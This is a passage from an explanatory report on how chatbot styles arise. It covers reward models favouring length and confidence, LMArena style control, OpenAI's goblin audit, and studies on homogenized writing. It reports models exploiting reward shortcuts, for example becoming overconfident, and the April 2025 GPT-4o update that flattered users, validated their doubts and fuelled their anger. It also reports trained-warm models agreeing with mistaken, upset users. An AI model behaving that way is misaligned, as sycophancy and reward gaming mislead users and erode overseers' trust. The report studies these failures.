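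All five also penalized answers that expressed doubt. When a correct answer began with a phrase like "I'm not entirely sure", accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. A chatbot trained on such scores would learn to sound certain. This affects users more than the number of headings does, because they may rely on the chatbot's tone to decide whether to check a fact.

Correcting one feature of style can also make another worse. Lamparth and colleagues trained a small Llama model with a penalty for long answers. Its answers became shorter, but it expressed more confidence and got more trivia questions wrong. Confidence and accuracy did not change when the model was trained without the penalty, so the penalty caused the change. Length and confidence had both raised the model's score, and when length was penalized, the model relied more on confidence.

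Lamparth and colleagues also prove that no test on a fixed set of answers can tell a successful correction from one that has shifted the problem, even if the testers know the true quality of every answer. Testers have to train a chatbot, or at least select answers, with the corrected scores and then look at several features of the resulting answers. The researchers surveyed 30 published correction methods and found none that had reported the necessary evidence.

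Checking only length would miss other shortcuts. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) studies training pairs in which one model wrote the preferred answers and another wrote the rejected ones. When both models came from the Qwen or Gemma family, length alone largely distinguished the preferred answers from the rejected ones. Answers from Olmo 2 models had no such difference in length, but for one pair of models a simple classifier could still separate them by markers such as bold type and hash signs. A chatbot trained on these answers could learn the preferred model's formatting without learning what made its answers better.

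### Style control on LMArena

Public rankings give developers another reason to please raters. The best known, Arena, began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a project of the research group LMSYS, and was later called LMArena before taking its current name. A visitor types a request, two unnamed models answer, and the visitor votes for one. The site turns these votes into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry formula, according to its *FAQ*. A model's rank therefore reflects both content and style, as a reward model's score does.

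In August 2024 the site introduced a way to estimate the effects of model strength and style separately. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes it as the usual formula with extra terms, so the difference d now has one part for the two models' strength and one for each difference in style: length, headers, bold type and lists. A single calculation finds the strengths and style weights that best fit all the votes. The formula divides each style difference by the two answers' combined total, so 40 tokens against 20 counts for much more than 520 against 500.

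Length had by far the largest weight, at 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold type. An answer one unit longer on the site's normalized scale would therefore win about 56% of votes against one from an equally strong model, the same split as in the invented example. When LMSYS left length out of the calculation, the weight on lists rose to 0.111, because answers with lists also tend to be long.

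The correction moved several models a long way. The site also has a separate ranking for hard requests, and the changes there were similar.

| Model | Overall rank, before and after | Hard requests, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 → 1 | 1 → 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 → 4 | 2 → 1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 → 10 | 14 → 7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 → 11 | 4 → 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 → 18 | 5 → 13 |

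GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap model, had puzzled observers by ranking near the top of Chatbot Arena. Interconnects' *GPT-4o-mini changed ChatBotArena* examined its contests with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and noted GPT-4o mini's distinctive lists and line breaks. But Claude also refused too many requests. Refusing is a fault of substance that also makes answers short, so the correction would attribute some of Claude's losses to length when refusals caused them.

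LMSYS acknowledges this kind of problem. Its analysis is observational, and an answer may be long because it includes useful reasoning, in which case style control removes credit the model earned. A controlled rank is better read as an estimate of how the model would do if its answers matched its rivals' in length and formatting than as a measure of its true quality.

Arena later found that tone mattered too. It had a Google model sort answers from very negative to very positive, then added tone and the number of emojis to the calculation as controls. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Neutral answers lost to all others except mildly negative ones. Very negative answers probably beat them because some users had asked the chatbot to insult them. With these controls, Grok-3 fell in the ranking and Claude 3.7 rose.

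These tastes have persisted over time and appear on more than one site. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* reports that the style weights stayed fairly stable in data up to July 2025. Scale AI, which supplies training data, runs a rival ranking, and its *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* also finds strong preferences for length and formatting. The tastes do vary with the task. In August 2025 LMArena did not apply style control to its new web search ranking, because style affected votes differently there (Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*). For ordinary text, the style-controlled ranking is now the default view, according to LLM Reference's *Chatbot Arena*.

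### The Llama 4 variant

In April 2025 Meta released its Llama 4 models and advertised an LMArena score of 1417 for one, Maverick. The score put it just below Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and above GPT-4o. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* reports that testers then noticed that the model on LMArena was not the one people could download. Meta had entered a variant it described as optimized for conversation. It told reporters that it experimented with many versions. heise online notes that the site did not specifically forbid customized models.

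LMArena published more than 2,000 of the variant's contests. The Decoder (2025) reported that the variant's answers were longer and more heavily formatted, with many emoticons. Users found the public version more concise, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduces, LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that the variant was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena changed its rules and added the public version, which Neowin reported ranked below rivals that were already months old. A Meta executive denied that the company had manipulated its results.

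The episode comes close to a natural experiment on a developer's choice. Meta had two versions of a model at the same time, and the more expressive one ranked far higher. It was also among the models that fell once the site controlled for tone and emojis. But the tuning may have changed more than style, so length and cheerfulness may not explain the whole gap. Meta released the plainer model to the public, so the high rank shows what voters rewarded in short contests, not what Meta wanted as a default.

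Developers can still use the site to choose a default. Companies test unreleased models there under codenames, often in several variants, and can release the one that does best. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) argued that this access, and the data that come with it, favour large companies. Arena disputed the size of the benefit, because the experiment behind the estimate used 500 fixed questions judged by a language model rather than by human voters. Even if the gain in rank is smaller than the paper estimated, developers still have an incentive to pick the variant with the most votes, which will tend to give long, friendly answers.

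### Overused words

Chatbots also overuse particular words, such as "delve" and "intricate", which have since become more common in people's own writing. Probably no developer asked for them. In *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, Tom Juzek and Zina Ward found no evidence that the model's design or its original training texts were responsible. Their comparisons between models were consistent with human feedback playing a part. Their online experiment with human readers was less clear, because participants seemed to react differently to "delve" than to the other words.

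Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, ran a more direct test with Meta's Llama. They first identified words that the model may have come to favour through feedback training. The list alone couldn't establish the cause, because developers also train models on example answers at about the same stage, and the writers of those examples may have liked the same words. So the researchers imitated the rating process by showing people pairs of texts, one with such words and one without. Participants systematically preferred the texts that contained them.

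This shows that ordinary rating could produce the habit, but not that it did so in Llama or ChatGPT. The participants were not Meta's or OpenAI's raters, and neither company has opened its rating data to this kind of check. Juzek and Ward also suggest that raters and users may have different expectations. A rater comparing two unfamiliar paragraphs may take "intricate" as a sign of care, but the rating process doesn't record the reaction of a user who sees the word for the twentieth time in a week and may take it as a sign of a chatbot.

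### OpenAI's goblin audit

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company investigated a similar problem with access to its own training process. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began to check for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" several times asked colleagues to add those words to the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The increases did not look alarming, and the company did not investigate them further for some months.

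The creatures became much more frequent with GPT-5.4, and staff looked at where they appeared. ChatGPT then had a personality preset called Nerdy, whose system prompt set the model up as a playful mentor who would "undercut pretension through playful use of language". Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", so the word appeared nearly 80 times as often per response under Nerdy as elsewhere. A general internet trend would have spread the mentions more evenly.

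The prompt explained some of the playfulness, but not why goblins increased from one model to the next. OpenAI suspected its training, so it compared outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that didn't. The reward signal designed to encourage the Nerdy style stood out, giving higher scores to the outputs with those words in 76.2% of the audited datasets.

The other third of the mentions came from users who had not chosen Nerdy. OpenAI tracked mentions of creatures during training, both with and without the Nerdy prompt. They increased by nearly the same proportion in both cases, even though the reward applied only with the prompt.

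Reusing model outputs probably spread the mentions of goblins further. Developers often use answers a model produced during training as examples for later training. If the reward favours playful answers and some of these mention goblins, the next model trained on them becomes more likely to mention goblins too. OpenAI found many such mentions in the example data for GPT-5.5, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

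OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy preset in March 2026, removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never had the Nerdy preset. OpenAI instructed Codex, its coding tool, not to mention such creatures unless they were clearly relevant. Gizmodo's *The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us* reported that this instruction appeared twice in the prompt.

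The link between the reward and the creatures is well supported, because the comparison held the task constant. The evidence for transfer is somewhat weaker. Two rates that rise together could share another cause, and OpenAI doesn't report training the same model without the Nerdy reward, a comparison that would settle the question. The goblins' return in a model without the preset fits the transfer explanation, and shows that a style can remain in the model after it is removed from the settings menu.

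### Choices and by-products

The goblin case is an unusually clear example of the difference between a choice and a by-product. OpenAI wrote the Nerdy prompt and built a reward for it, so playfulness was a choice. The creatures were a by-product, because the reward did not distinguish a playful answer from one that mentioned a goblin. In the length-penalty experiment, the researchers chose brevity and also got overconfidence. Since a single decision can produce both intended and unintended traits, it makes little sense to ask whether a developer "chose" a whole style.

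It is more useful to ask about each feature separately, and to ask who knew about it. Meta knew it had tuned its variant for conversation, even if nobody specified how many emoticons it should use. The use of "delve" could grow without anyone noticing until readers complained. The goblins were an unnoticed by-product until November 2025, when the company measured them and left them alone, which was reasonable given how harmless they looked. Long answers have been a known by-product since at least 2023, so a developer who trains on ordinary votes today and gets a wordy model has not exactly chosen wordiness, but could have predicted it.

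Harmlessness also made this case easy to investigate. A strange noun is simple to count, and users find it funny. Flattery is harder to detect because there is no single word to search for. When an update made GPT-4o sycophantic in April 2025, each answer could look like ordinary friendliness when read alone.

### How alike different developers' models are

People could avoid an accidental effect of one company's training by switching models, if other companies' models didn't share it. In *We're Different, We're the Same* (2025), Emily Wenger and Yoed Kenett tested whether switching gives users more variety. They gave 22 models and 102 people standard creativity tests, such as thinking of unusual uses for an everyday object. The models' answers resembled each other much more than the people's answers did, even after the researchers allowed for differences in how models and people structure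 a response.

*Artificial Hivemind* (2025), by Liwei Jiang and colleagues, used requests closer to everyday ones, drawn from a collection of 26,000 open-ended questions that users had put to chatbots. Individual models repeated themselves, and models from different developers often gave very similar answers. When the researchers asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, most of the answers described time as a river, and a smaller group described it as a weaver.

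Both studies mainly measure similarity of ideas. Two models can both compare time to a river while only one uses headings. LMArena's style control could change models' rankings only because their length and formatting differed. The evidence for shared content is therefore stronger than the evidence for a shared layout, though content may matter more to someone who wants help with a wedding speech.

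Several causes could make models alike, and neither study separates them. Developers train on overlapping web text. Makers of open models, at least, also use the same preference data, and some developers train on the outputs of other companies' models. Fein and colleagues found that reward models score text higher or lower depending on how closely it resembles particular models' writing. A developer who uses such a reward model would pull a new chatbot towards an existing one's style, quite possibly without knowing which one.

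The scoring formula may also contribute, because it gives each answer one score for everybody. If 60% of raters like lists and 40% like prose, the reward model learns only that lists are slightly better, not that there are two groups, and training then amplifies that slight preference. Jiang and colleagues had 25 people judge each answer in a set and found that reward models matched human ratings less well where the raters' tastes differed, even when the answers were similar in overall quality.

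## Incidents in which a chatbot's default tone changed

In 2025 OpenAI twice gave ChatGPT a new default tone that many users disliked. The April version flattered people, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. The August version struck many as cold, and OpenAI made it warmer. These people were using ChatGPT for their own purposes, so their reactions are better evidence of how much users care about tone than a laboratory test would be. But each release changed many things at once, so the causes of the reactions are harder to identify than in a laboratory test.

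### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, on 24 and 25 April. The company wanted the default personality to feel more intuitive, but the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI published a short explanation of what went wrong, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on 29 April and a longer one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, on 2 May.

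At this stage of training, OpenAI combines reward signals from several sources, covering matters such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. A thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users' ratings can also favour agreeable answers. The update also included changes meant to make better use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. OpenAI called this an early assessment and did not report retraining the model without the thumbs data, so it is unknown how much the thumbs signal contributed.

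Before the release, OpenAI ran automated tests, had experienced staff talk to the model and tried it on a small number of users. The automated results were generally good and the users seemed to like the model. Some staff testers said it "felt" slightly off, and some were worried about the change in tone and style, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy among its release checks, although it had instructed models in its Model Spec to avoid it. The company released the model because of the good test results and user response, despite the testers' concerns, and later wrote that "this was the wrong call".

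The users in the trial and the users who complained after the launch seem to have disagreed about the new tone. OpenAI says it paid too much attention to short-term feedback and too little to how people's use of ChatGPT develops over time. Compliments can become tiresome with repetition, but it is also possible that most users still liked the new tone and a minority objected loudly. OpenAI published no figures that would distinguish between these explanations.

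By Sunday 27 April the company had decided that the model's behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the system prompt that night, which quickly removed much of the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then promised to treat personality problems as a possible reason to block a release, as it would hallucination (stating false things as fact) or deception. This would apply even if the only evidence was testers' impressions and the user trial looked good. It began adding sycophancy tests to its release checks and planned an optional early-testing phase. It also promised to announce subtle changes in advance. It had not announced the April update because it expected the effect to be small.

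In its explanation, OpenAI partly blamed users' ratings. A study from Meta, *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), suggests that such ratings vary a good deal in how much they reward agreement. The researchers counted agreement as sycophantic only when the user's claim called for correction or resistance. In the three collections of human preference data they examined, raters chose the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6 percentage points in a collection from paid annotators, 8.6 in votes from Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in a collection made in five countries. The preference was often strongest where the user was right.

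When users made moral or interpersonal claims that the researchers' grader judged invalid, Arena's voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while the five-country annotators slightly favoured the less agreeable one. Like Arena's voters, people who press the thumbs buttons in ChatGPT are judging answers to their own questions, so their ratings may also favour agreeable answers to such claims.

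Bhattacharjee and colleagues found a larger effect from information about the user. Across 14 models, placing a matching user profile directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 points. OpenAI had seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence that it did so broadly. The Meta result makes a broader effect more plausible, though it used synthetic profiles and questions.

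### The launch of GPT-5 in August 2025

When OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August, it removed GPT-4o and seven other models from ChatGPT, according to TechRound. Willison (2025) noted that accounts lost the old models as soon as they received GPT-5, and that conversations begun with GPT-4o reopened in GPT-5. A user could therefore return to a months-long conversation and find that the next reply had a different tone.

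Users complained on Reddit and elsewhere that GPT-5's answers were shorter and less engaging, and some suspected OpenAI of cutting costs (TechCentral.ie, *OpenAI tweaks GPT-5 to make it 'warmer and less annoying'*, 2025). *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2025) described people who had lost a model that had been their therapist, friend or romantic partner. These users had valued the model mostly for its default tone.

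Users also complained that GPT-5 was slow and had tighter message limits. Its mechanism for choosing automatically between faster and more thorough ways of answering failed for part of the first day. In a post that Willison reproduces, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the failure made the model seem "way dumber". Some people who called GPT-5 cold may have been reacting to poor answers.

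On 8 August, a day after the launch, Altman said that Plus subscribers could keep using GPT-4o while OpenAI watched how many did. By 12 August, all paying users could select it from the menu again. This was not the flattering version that OpenAI had withdrawn in April, so the users who complained were not necessarily asking for more flattery.

The speed of this reversal shows that the complaints mattered to the company, but not how many users shared them. People who miss a model are more likely to post about it than people who are content with the new one. The return of GPT-4o to paying users is also weak evidence of what users on the free plan wanted, since they may use ChatGPT for different things.

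On 15 August OpenAI began making GPT-5 itself "warmer and friendlier" because users had found it too formal, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just made GPT-5 'warmer and friendlier' with a big personality update*. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates GPT-5 tone to sound warmer after user feedback* reported that the model would now use phrases such as "good question" and "great start" more often, and that OpenAI found no increase in flattery in its internal tests. This change also drew complaints.

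Whether that result is reassuring depends on what the tests measured. Saying "Good question" doesn't endorse a false belief, so it would pass the kind of test Meta used for inappropriate agreement. But if a chatbot says it after every question, users can't tell from it whether their question was good, and some would call that flattery.

### Presets and tone controls

After the April incident, OpenAI wrote that with 500 million people using ChatGPT each week, "a single default can't capture every preference", and promised to let users choose from several default personalities. During the August dispute, Altman wrote that "the real solution" was to let users customize ChatGPT's style much more, in a post quoted in The Tech Outlook's *OpenAI to rollout a friendlier ChatGPT-5 personality with subtle phrases* (2025).

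OpenAI released the first four presets, Cynic, Robot, Listener and Nerd, with GPT-5. It added Professional, Candid and Quirky with GPT-5.1 in November 2025. In December it introduced separate settings for warmth, enthusiasm, headers and lists, and emoji, according to Engadget's *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are* (2025). Users can set each to More, Default or Less. OpenAI's help page *Characteristics in ChatGPT* illustrates the settings with a request for job interview tips. With warmth set to More, the reply begins "You've got this. A little prep goes a long way".

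The December settings let users adjust friendliness and the use of bullet points separately. A preset combines several features, sometimes including unintended ones such as the Nerdy preset's references to goblins, and the user has to accept them all.

A chosen preset doesn't apply everywhere. OpenAI explains on another help page that ChatGPT writes ordinary code even for a user who has selected Friendly. A saved memory can also outweigh the preset, for instance if the user once said they prefer serious answers. ChatGPT may therefore depart from the default even for someone who has never opened the settings.

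This makes it hard to say what share of users customize their style, even in principle. OpenAI describes new controls in its release notes but doesn't report there how many people have changed one. The nearest published figure, the Nerdy preset's 2.5% share of ChatGPT's responses, is too narrow to show whether most users keep the default style. It covers only one preset, and because it counts responses rather than users, a small number of heavy users could account for much of it. It also excludes custom instructions, which are standing requests that users write themselves.

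On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and it did so only 15 days later, on 13 February. Altman had promised "plenty of notice", and OpenAI later gave users of o3, another old model, 90 days. Businesses could still build on GPT-4o through the API at that point. OpenAI also retired the original GPT-5 from ChatGPT on 13 February. Users had complained about that model and had wanted GPT-4o back.

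OpenAI then replaced GPT-5.1 on 11 March, about four months after its launch, and ChatGPT automatically continued existing conversations with newer models. Between these replacements, OpenAI also revised the tone of individual models several times. Frequent changes give any one tone less time to become a norm, though a trait that persisted across models could still become one. The complaints and release notes can't show whether this has happened, because they don't record how users themselves write.

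The latest change, to layout, came on 7 October 2026, when OpenAI introduced Intelligent UI for GPT-6. The *ChatGPT release notes* describe it as combining text, visuals and interactive elements to suit the question. ChatGPT can choose the format automatically, and might answer with a diagram, a working calculator or plain text. The December 2025 settings let users say how many lists they wanted, whereas Intelligent UI leaves more of the decision about format to the model, including for people who have never expressed a preference.

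### Whether a warmer tone costs accuracy

In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) of the Oxford Internet Institute tested whether a chatbot can become kinder without becoming less reliable, as a warmth setting implies. They took 1,617 shared ChatGPT conversations and had GPT-4o rewrite the 3,667 replies in a warmer style. The rewritten replies had more expressions of empathy, informal wording and validating phrases, but were supposed to keep the same facts. The researchers compared 50 of them with the originals.

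They then trained five models on the warm replies: a small and a large Llama model, Mistral Small, a mid-sized Qwen model and GPT-4o. Before and after training, each model answered 125 questions about disinformation and 500 questions from each of three tests, on trivia, common misconceptions and medical knowledge. GPT-4o marked the free-text answers, and the researchers checked its marking against human judgements.

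The original models got between 4% and 35% of answers wrong, depending on the test. After warmth training, errors rose by 8.6 percentage points on the medical questions, 8.4 on misconceptions, 5.4 on disinformation and 4.9 on trivia. The average rise was 7.43 points, which is a better summary than the 10 to 30 points given in the paper's abstract, because the average rise was below 10 points on all four tests. The Oxford Internet Institute's page about the study (2026) gives the example of the false advice to cough during a heart attack. Most models call this advice a hoax, while a warm one might call coughing "an interesting response".

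The researchers repeated the questions with an added personal statement, because people who ask for advice often mention how they feel. The gap between the warm and original models was much wider when the statement expressed sadness.

| Statement added to the question | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| None | 7.43 |
| Any emotion | 8.87 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| How much was at stake | 7.42 |
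| Any relationship with the chatbot | 6.55 |
| Admiration or deference | 5.24 |

Anger, happiness and closeness to the chatbot made no clear difference. The researchers also added a false belief to some questions, such as "I think the answer is London" after a question about the capital of France. All the models then made more errors, and the warm models' error rate was 11 percentage points higher than the originals'. When a question contained both a false belief and an emotion, the gap was 12.1 points. A warm model is therefore more likely to agree with a user who is upset and mistaken, which resembles the behaviour OpenAI described after the April update.

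Any additional training can damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues looked for other explanations for the warm models' errors. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except that the small Llama model lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. They also refused harmful requests about as often. Their shorter answers might have been less accurate, but controlling for length reduced the average rise in errors only from 7.43 to 6.99 points.

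The most informative check was to train three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style, meaning direct, concise and unemotional. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the original models' to 13 points lower. If the conversations or the training procedure had caused the warm models' error rates to rise, the cold models' rates should have risen too. This comparison has two weaknesses. Cold and warm rewrites may differ in more than warmth, and the researchers had to train the cold GPT-4o more gently than the warm one because its training was unstable. They used identical training settings for the cold and warm versions of the other two models, and the cold versions of these also made fewer errors.

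The researchers also used a system prompt to ask three models to be warm, without retraining them. Accuracy again tended to fall, but the drops were smaller and less consistent.

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, challenged the conclusion. They pointed out that Ibrahim and colleagues had not trained a model on the conversations with their original replies. They built a larger version of the dataset, with 15,870 conversations, and trained three small models on either the original replies or warm rewrites. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on the three accuracy tests that both teams used.

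| Model | Test | Before training | Original replies | Warm replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Trivia | 66 | 64 | 60 |
| Llama | Misconceptions | 74 | 65 | 65 |
| Llama | Medical | 59 | 57 | 56 |
| Qwen | Trivia | 54 | 49 | 45 |
| Qwen | Misconceptions | 82 | 73 | 76 |
| Qwen | Medical | 66 | 63 | 62 |
| DeepSeek | Trivia | 49 | 35 | 44 |
| DeepSeek | Misconceptions | 73 | 70 | 71 |
| DeepSeek | Medical | 68 | 58 | 59 |

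Training on the original replies reduced accuracy in all nine comparisons, often by as much as training on the warm ones. Shi and colleagues attribute most of the loss to the mismatch between chatty, many-turn conversations and short factual tests. A reader who compared only the first and last columns would wrongly attribute this loss to warmth.

This is a serious objection to the size of the Oxford estimate, at least for small models, but it doesn't refute the finding itself. Shi and colleagues tested only small models and had no cold version. The Oxford team made its cold versions from larger models that lost little from training on the same kind of data. Neither team trained the same model on original, warm and cold replies, which would show how much of the loss comes from each.

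The tests also differed in form. Shi and colleagues used multiple choice for the medical and misconception questions, which leaves a model little room to soften a correction or go along with a user. The Oxford team had also found hardly any loss on a multiple-choice test of knowledge. Trivia was the only test in the table that both teams ran with free-text answers. On that test, the Llama and Qwen models scored 4 points lower with warm replies than with the original ones, but DeepSeek scored 9 points higher.

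The newer study's clearest sign that warmth can lower accuracy came from its system prompts, where training data can't be the explanation. When Shi and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini the Oxford team's warm instructions, its accuracy on trivia fell from 73% to 62%. Its best trivia score of any prompt they tried came when they told it to be warm about emotional matters and direct about facts. For the small Llama model, the warm instructions lowered the score in medical reasoning from 43% to 22% but raised the score in mathematics from 39% to 65%, perhaps because the long prompt also helped it to reason in steps.

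The newer study also did not find the same weakness with emotional users. Adding a sad, angry, happy or desperate remark to a question made the models slightly less sycophantic, if anything. These remarks did disrupt medical reasoning, and the untrained Llama model sometimes referred people who had asked a medical question to crisis services. Shi and colleagues measured sycophancy with forced choices between two answers. All three models had agreed with the user more than 90% of the time on this test before any training, so it could hardly detect a further increase in sycophancy.

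Together, the two studies make it likely that some ways of adding warmth reduce accuracy, by an amount that depends on the model and the method. They don't establish that OpenAI's warmth setting has this effect, and they don't reproduce the April update, in which OpenAI rewarded answers that users approved of rather than only rewriting old answers in a kinder tone.

Developers can also try to teach a model when to be warm. In October 2025 OpenAI added examples to its Model Spec in which the model acknowledges a distressed person's feelings without reinforcing ungrounded beliefs. Shi and colleagues tried something similar with 4,803 training examples that used a warm tone for emotional support, a direct one for mathematics and a firm one where users were likely to want agreement. After this training, the small Llama model still resisted the user's view only 9.6% of the time, up from 3.7%.

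## Records of writing and speech before and after ChatGPT

To find out whether people are starting to write like chatbots, researchers compare large collections of texts from before and after 30 November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. Certain words and habits spread quickly after the release, but the evidence that texts have become more alike is mixed and depends heavily on what the researchers measured. Nature's *Bland new world* (2026) reports a worry among researchers that generative AI is homogenizing culture and thought, which is a broader claim than the collections support so far.

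### How the comparisons work

A before-and-after study needs a measure of style, a date on which something changed, and some estimate of what would have happened anyway.

The simplest measure counts words that chatbots overuse, such as "delve". A rising count suggests that chatbots have influenced some of the texts in a collection. It can't establish that writing styles are converging, because a small group of heavy users could account for the whole rise. Measuring convergence directly requires comparing texts with each other, for example by calculating variance, the average squared distance of each text's score from the mean score.

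Many studies instead measure how varied the vocabulary is within each text, which can rise even as writers become more alike. Suppose three writers score 2, 5 and 8 for richness of vocabulary, and a chatbot's help raises their scores to 7, 8 and 9. Each text is richer, and the average rises from 5 to 8, but the variance falls from 6 to 0.67, so the writers are much more alike. One study could correctly report more diversity and another less, depending on whether they measured variety within texts or differences between writers.

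Other things changed around the time ChatGPT was released, and some trends were already under way, so a change after its release may not be due to ChatGPT. Researchers therefore check the earlier trend, look at words or groups that ChatGPT shouldn't have affected, or repeat the analysis with a false release date to see whether the method finds a change where there was none.

Texts that involve AI are also hard to identify. One widely used detector, Binoculars, scores how predictable a text is to a language model, since models tend to choose likely words. In earlier benchmarks, it caught more than 95% of model-written texts and wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of human ones. But many people write a draft themselves and have a chatbot revise it. In *Human-LLM Coevolution*, Geng and Trotta (2025) had GPT-4o mini revise abstracts from arXiv, an online archive of research papers, and found that Binoculars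 barely separated the revised abstracts from the originals. The detector's average score for published abstracts also stayed flat over the years, although the frequencies of particular words clearly changed.

The share of AI-modified text is easier to estimate for a whole collection. Liang et al. (2025) estimated it for research papers by modelling word use, without judging any single paper. In tests on mixtures with a known share of AI-modified text, from none to 25%, the method's error stayed below 3.5%.

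### Stories, local news and abstracts since 2018

Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) measured differences between texts directly in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*. *Nature Human Behaviour* published the work in August 2026. The study covers seven datasets and more than 880,000 texts, but the researchers used only three of the datasets, with about 778,000 texts, to compare texts from before and after ChatGPT. To answer a different question, they had AI models rewrite existing texts.

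In the before-and-after part, they gave every text a score for complexity. The score averages five measures, including the share of distinct words, the number of words that occur only once, and the distance between grammatically linked words. For each month they calculated how much the texts varied on these measures, and then fitted a line that could bend or jump at ChatGPT's release:

variance = starting level + a × time + b × (1 after the release, 0 before) + c × time since the release

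Here a is the overall trend, b is any sudden jump at the release, and c is the change in the trend afterwards.

| Collection | Texts | Overall trend (a) | Jump at release (b) | Change in trend (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short stories on Reddit | 318,490 | None clear | None clear | Downward |
| Local news on Patch | 379,583 | Slightly upward | Large drop | Downward, barely significant |
| Computer science abstracts on arXiv | 80,238 | Downward | None clear | Further downward |

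The trend turned downward in all three collections, which is direct evidence that published texts became more alike. Average scores rose over the same period, as in the example of the three writers.

It is less certain how much of this ChatGPT caused. The arXiv abstracts were already converging before ChatGPT's release, so chatbots could explain only the acceleration. The news articles converged abruptly at the release, when few of Patch's contributors can have been using ChatGPT, so something else at the site may have contributed. The news data also end in November 2023. The study has no comparison collection that chatbots couldn't have affected, so it can't rule out other changes from the same period.

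Sourati and colleagues also tested whether the share of AI-written texts in earlier months improved predictions of the variance based on its own history. It did for arXiv, using the previous five months, and for Reddit, using the previous 20, but not for Patch. The Reddit result rests on little data, because ChatGPT had been available for 24 months when the data ended and only the last four of those months came after a full 20 months of ChatGPT. The researchers identified AI texts with Binoculars, which probably missed many abstracts that authors had only polished with a chatbot.

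### The rewriting test

Sourati and colleagues also ran an experiment that did not compare writing over time. They had three models rewrite 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 arXiv abstracts, all from before ChatGPT, and the variance of writing complexity fell by 21–50%. News reports of the study are most likely to repeat this figure, but it measures what happens when a model rewrites every text in a set, not how much variety writing on Reddit or arXiv has lost.

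The researchers used a dozen instructions and give detailed results for two, a request to rephrase the text and a request to correct its grammar and syntax. The percentages below are calculated from the variances they report.

| Model and instruction | Change in variance, arXiv | Change in variance, Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Pro, rephrase | −21% | −16% (not significant) |
| Gemini Pro, grammar | −18% | −24% |
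| GPT-3.5, rephrase | −22% | −31% |
| GPT-3.5, grammar | −21% | −25% |
| Llama 3, rephrase | −29% | −51% |
| Llama 3, grammar | +23% (not significant) | −24% |

Variance fell in 11 of the 12 cases, and in 10 of those it fell by more than chance would explain. Neither instruction named a style, so the models used their default. Even a request for better grammar usually made the texts more alike.

Only the rewriting changed, so this test gives much better evidence of cause than the monthly trends do. But it doesn't show how much of the rewriting a writer would keep, and the three models are several generations old.

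The rewritten texts kept most of their meaning by an automatic measure, with 87% of the pairs scoring above 0.95 out of 1, but they revealed less about their authors. Sourati and colleagues trained classifiers to predict traits such as age group, personality and party from people's original texts, then applied them to the rewritten versions. The classifiers' performance fell by about six percentage points on average. After rewriting, they also misclassified authors more often as older, male or Democrats, and less often as highly empathetic. If these results are right, the models' default style resembles some people's writing more than others', though nobody asked for this.

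The journal's press release, Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), concludes that language-based assessments in mental healthcare and recruitment could become less reliable. That may be true, but part of the drop could have occurred because the classifiers were trained only on original texts and the rewritten ones were unfamiliar. The evidence on age, gender and party also comes from speeches by 710 members of the US Congress, who are not typical chatbot users.

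The researchers count a link between a word type and a trait as lost when it stops being statistically significant, which can happen even if the link barely changes. The link between negative emotion words and gender did shrink by more than half, but the correlation between pronouns and extraversion, which was tiny to begin with, only fell from 0.064 to 0.055.

### Research papers

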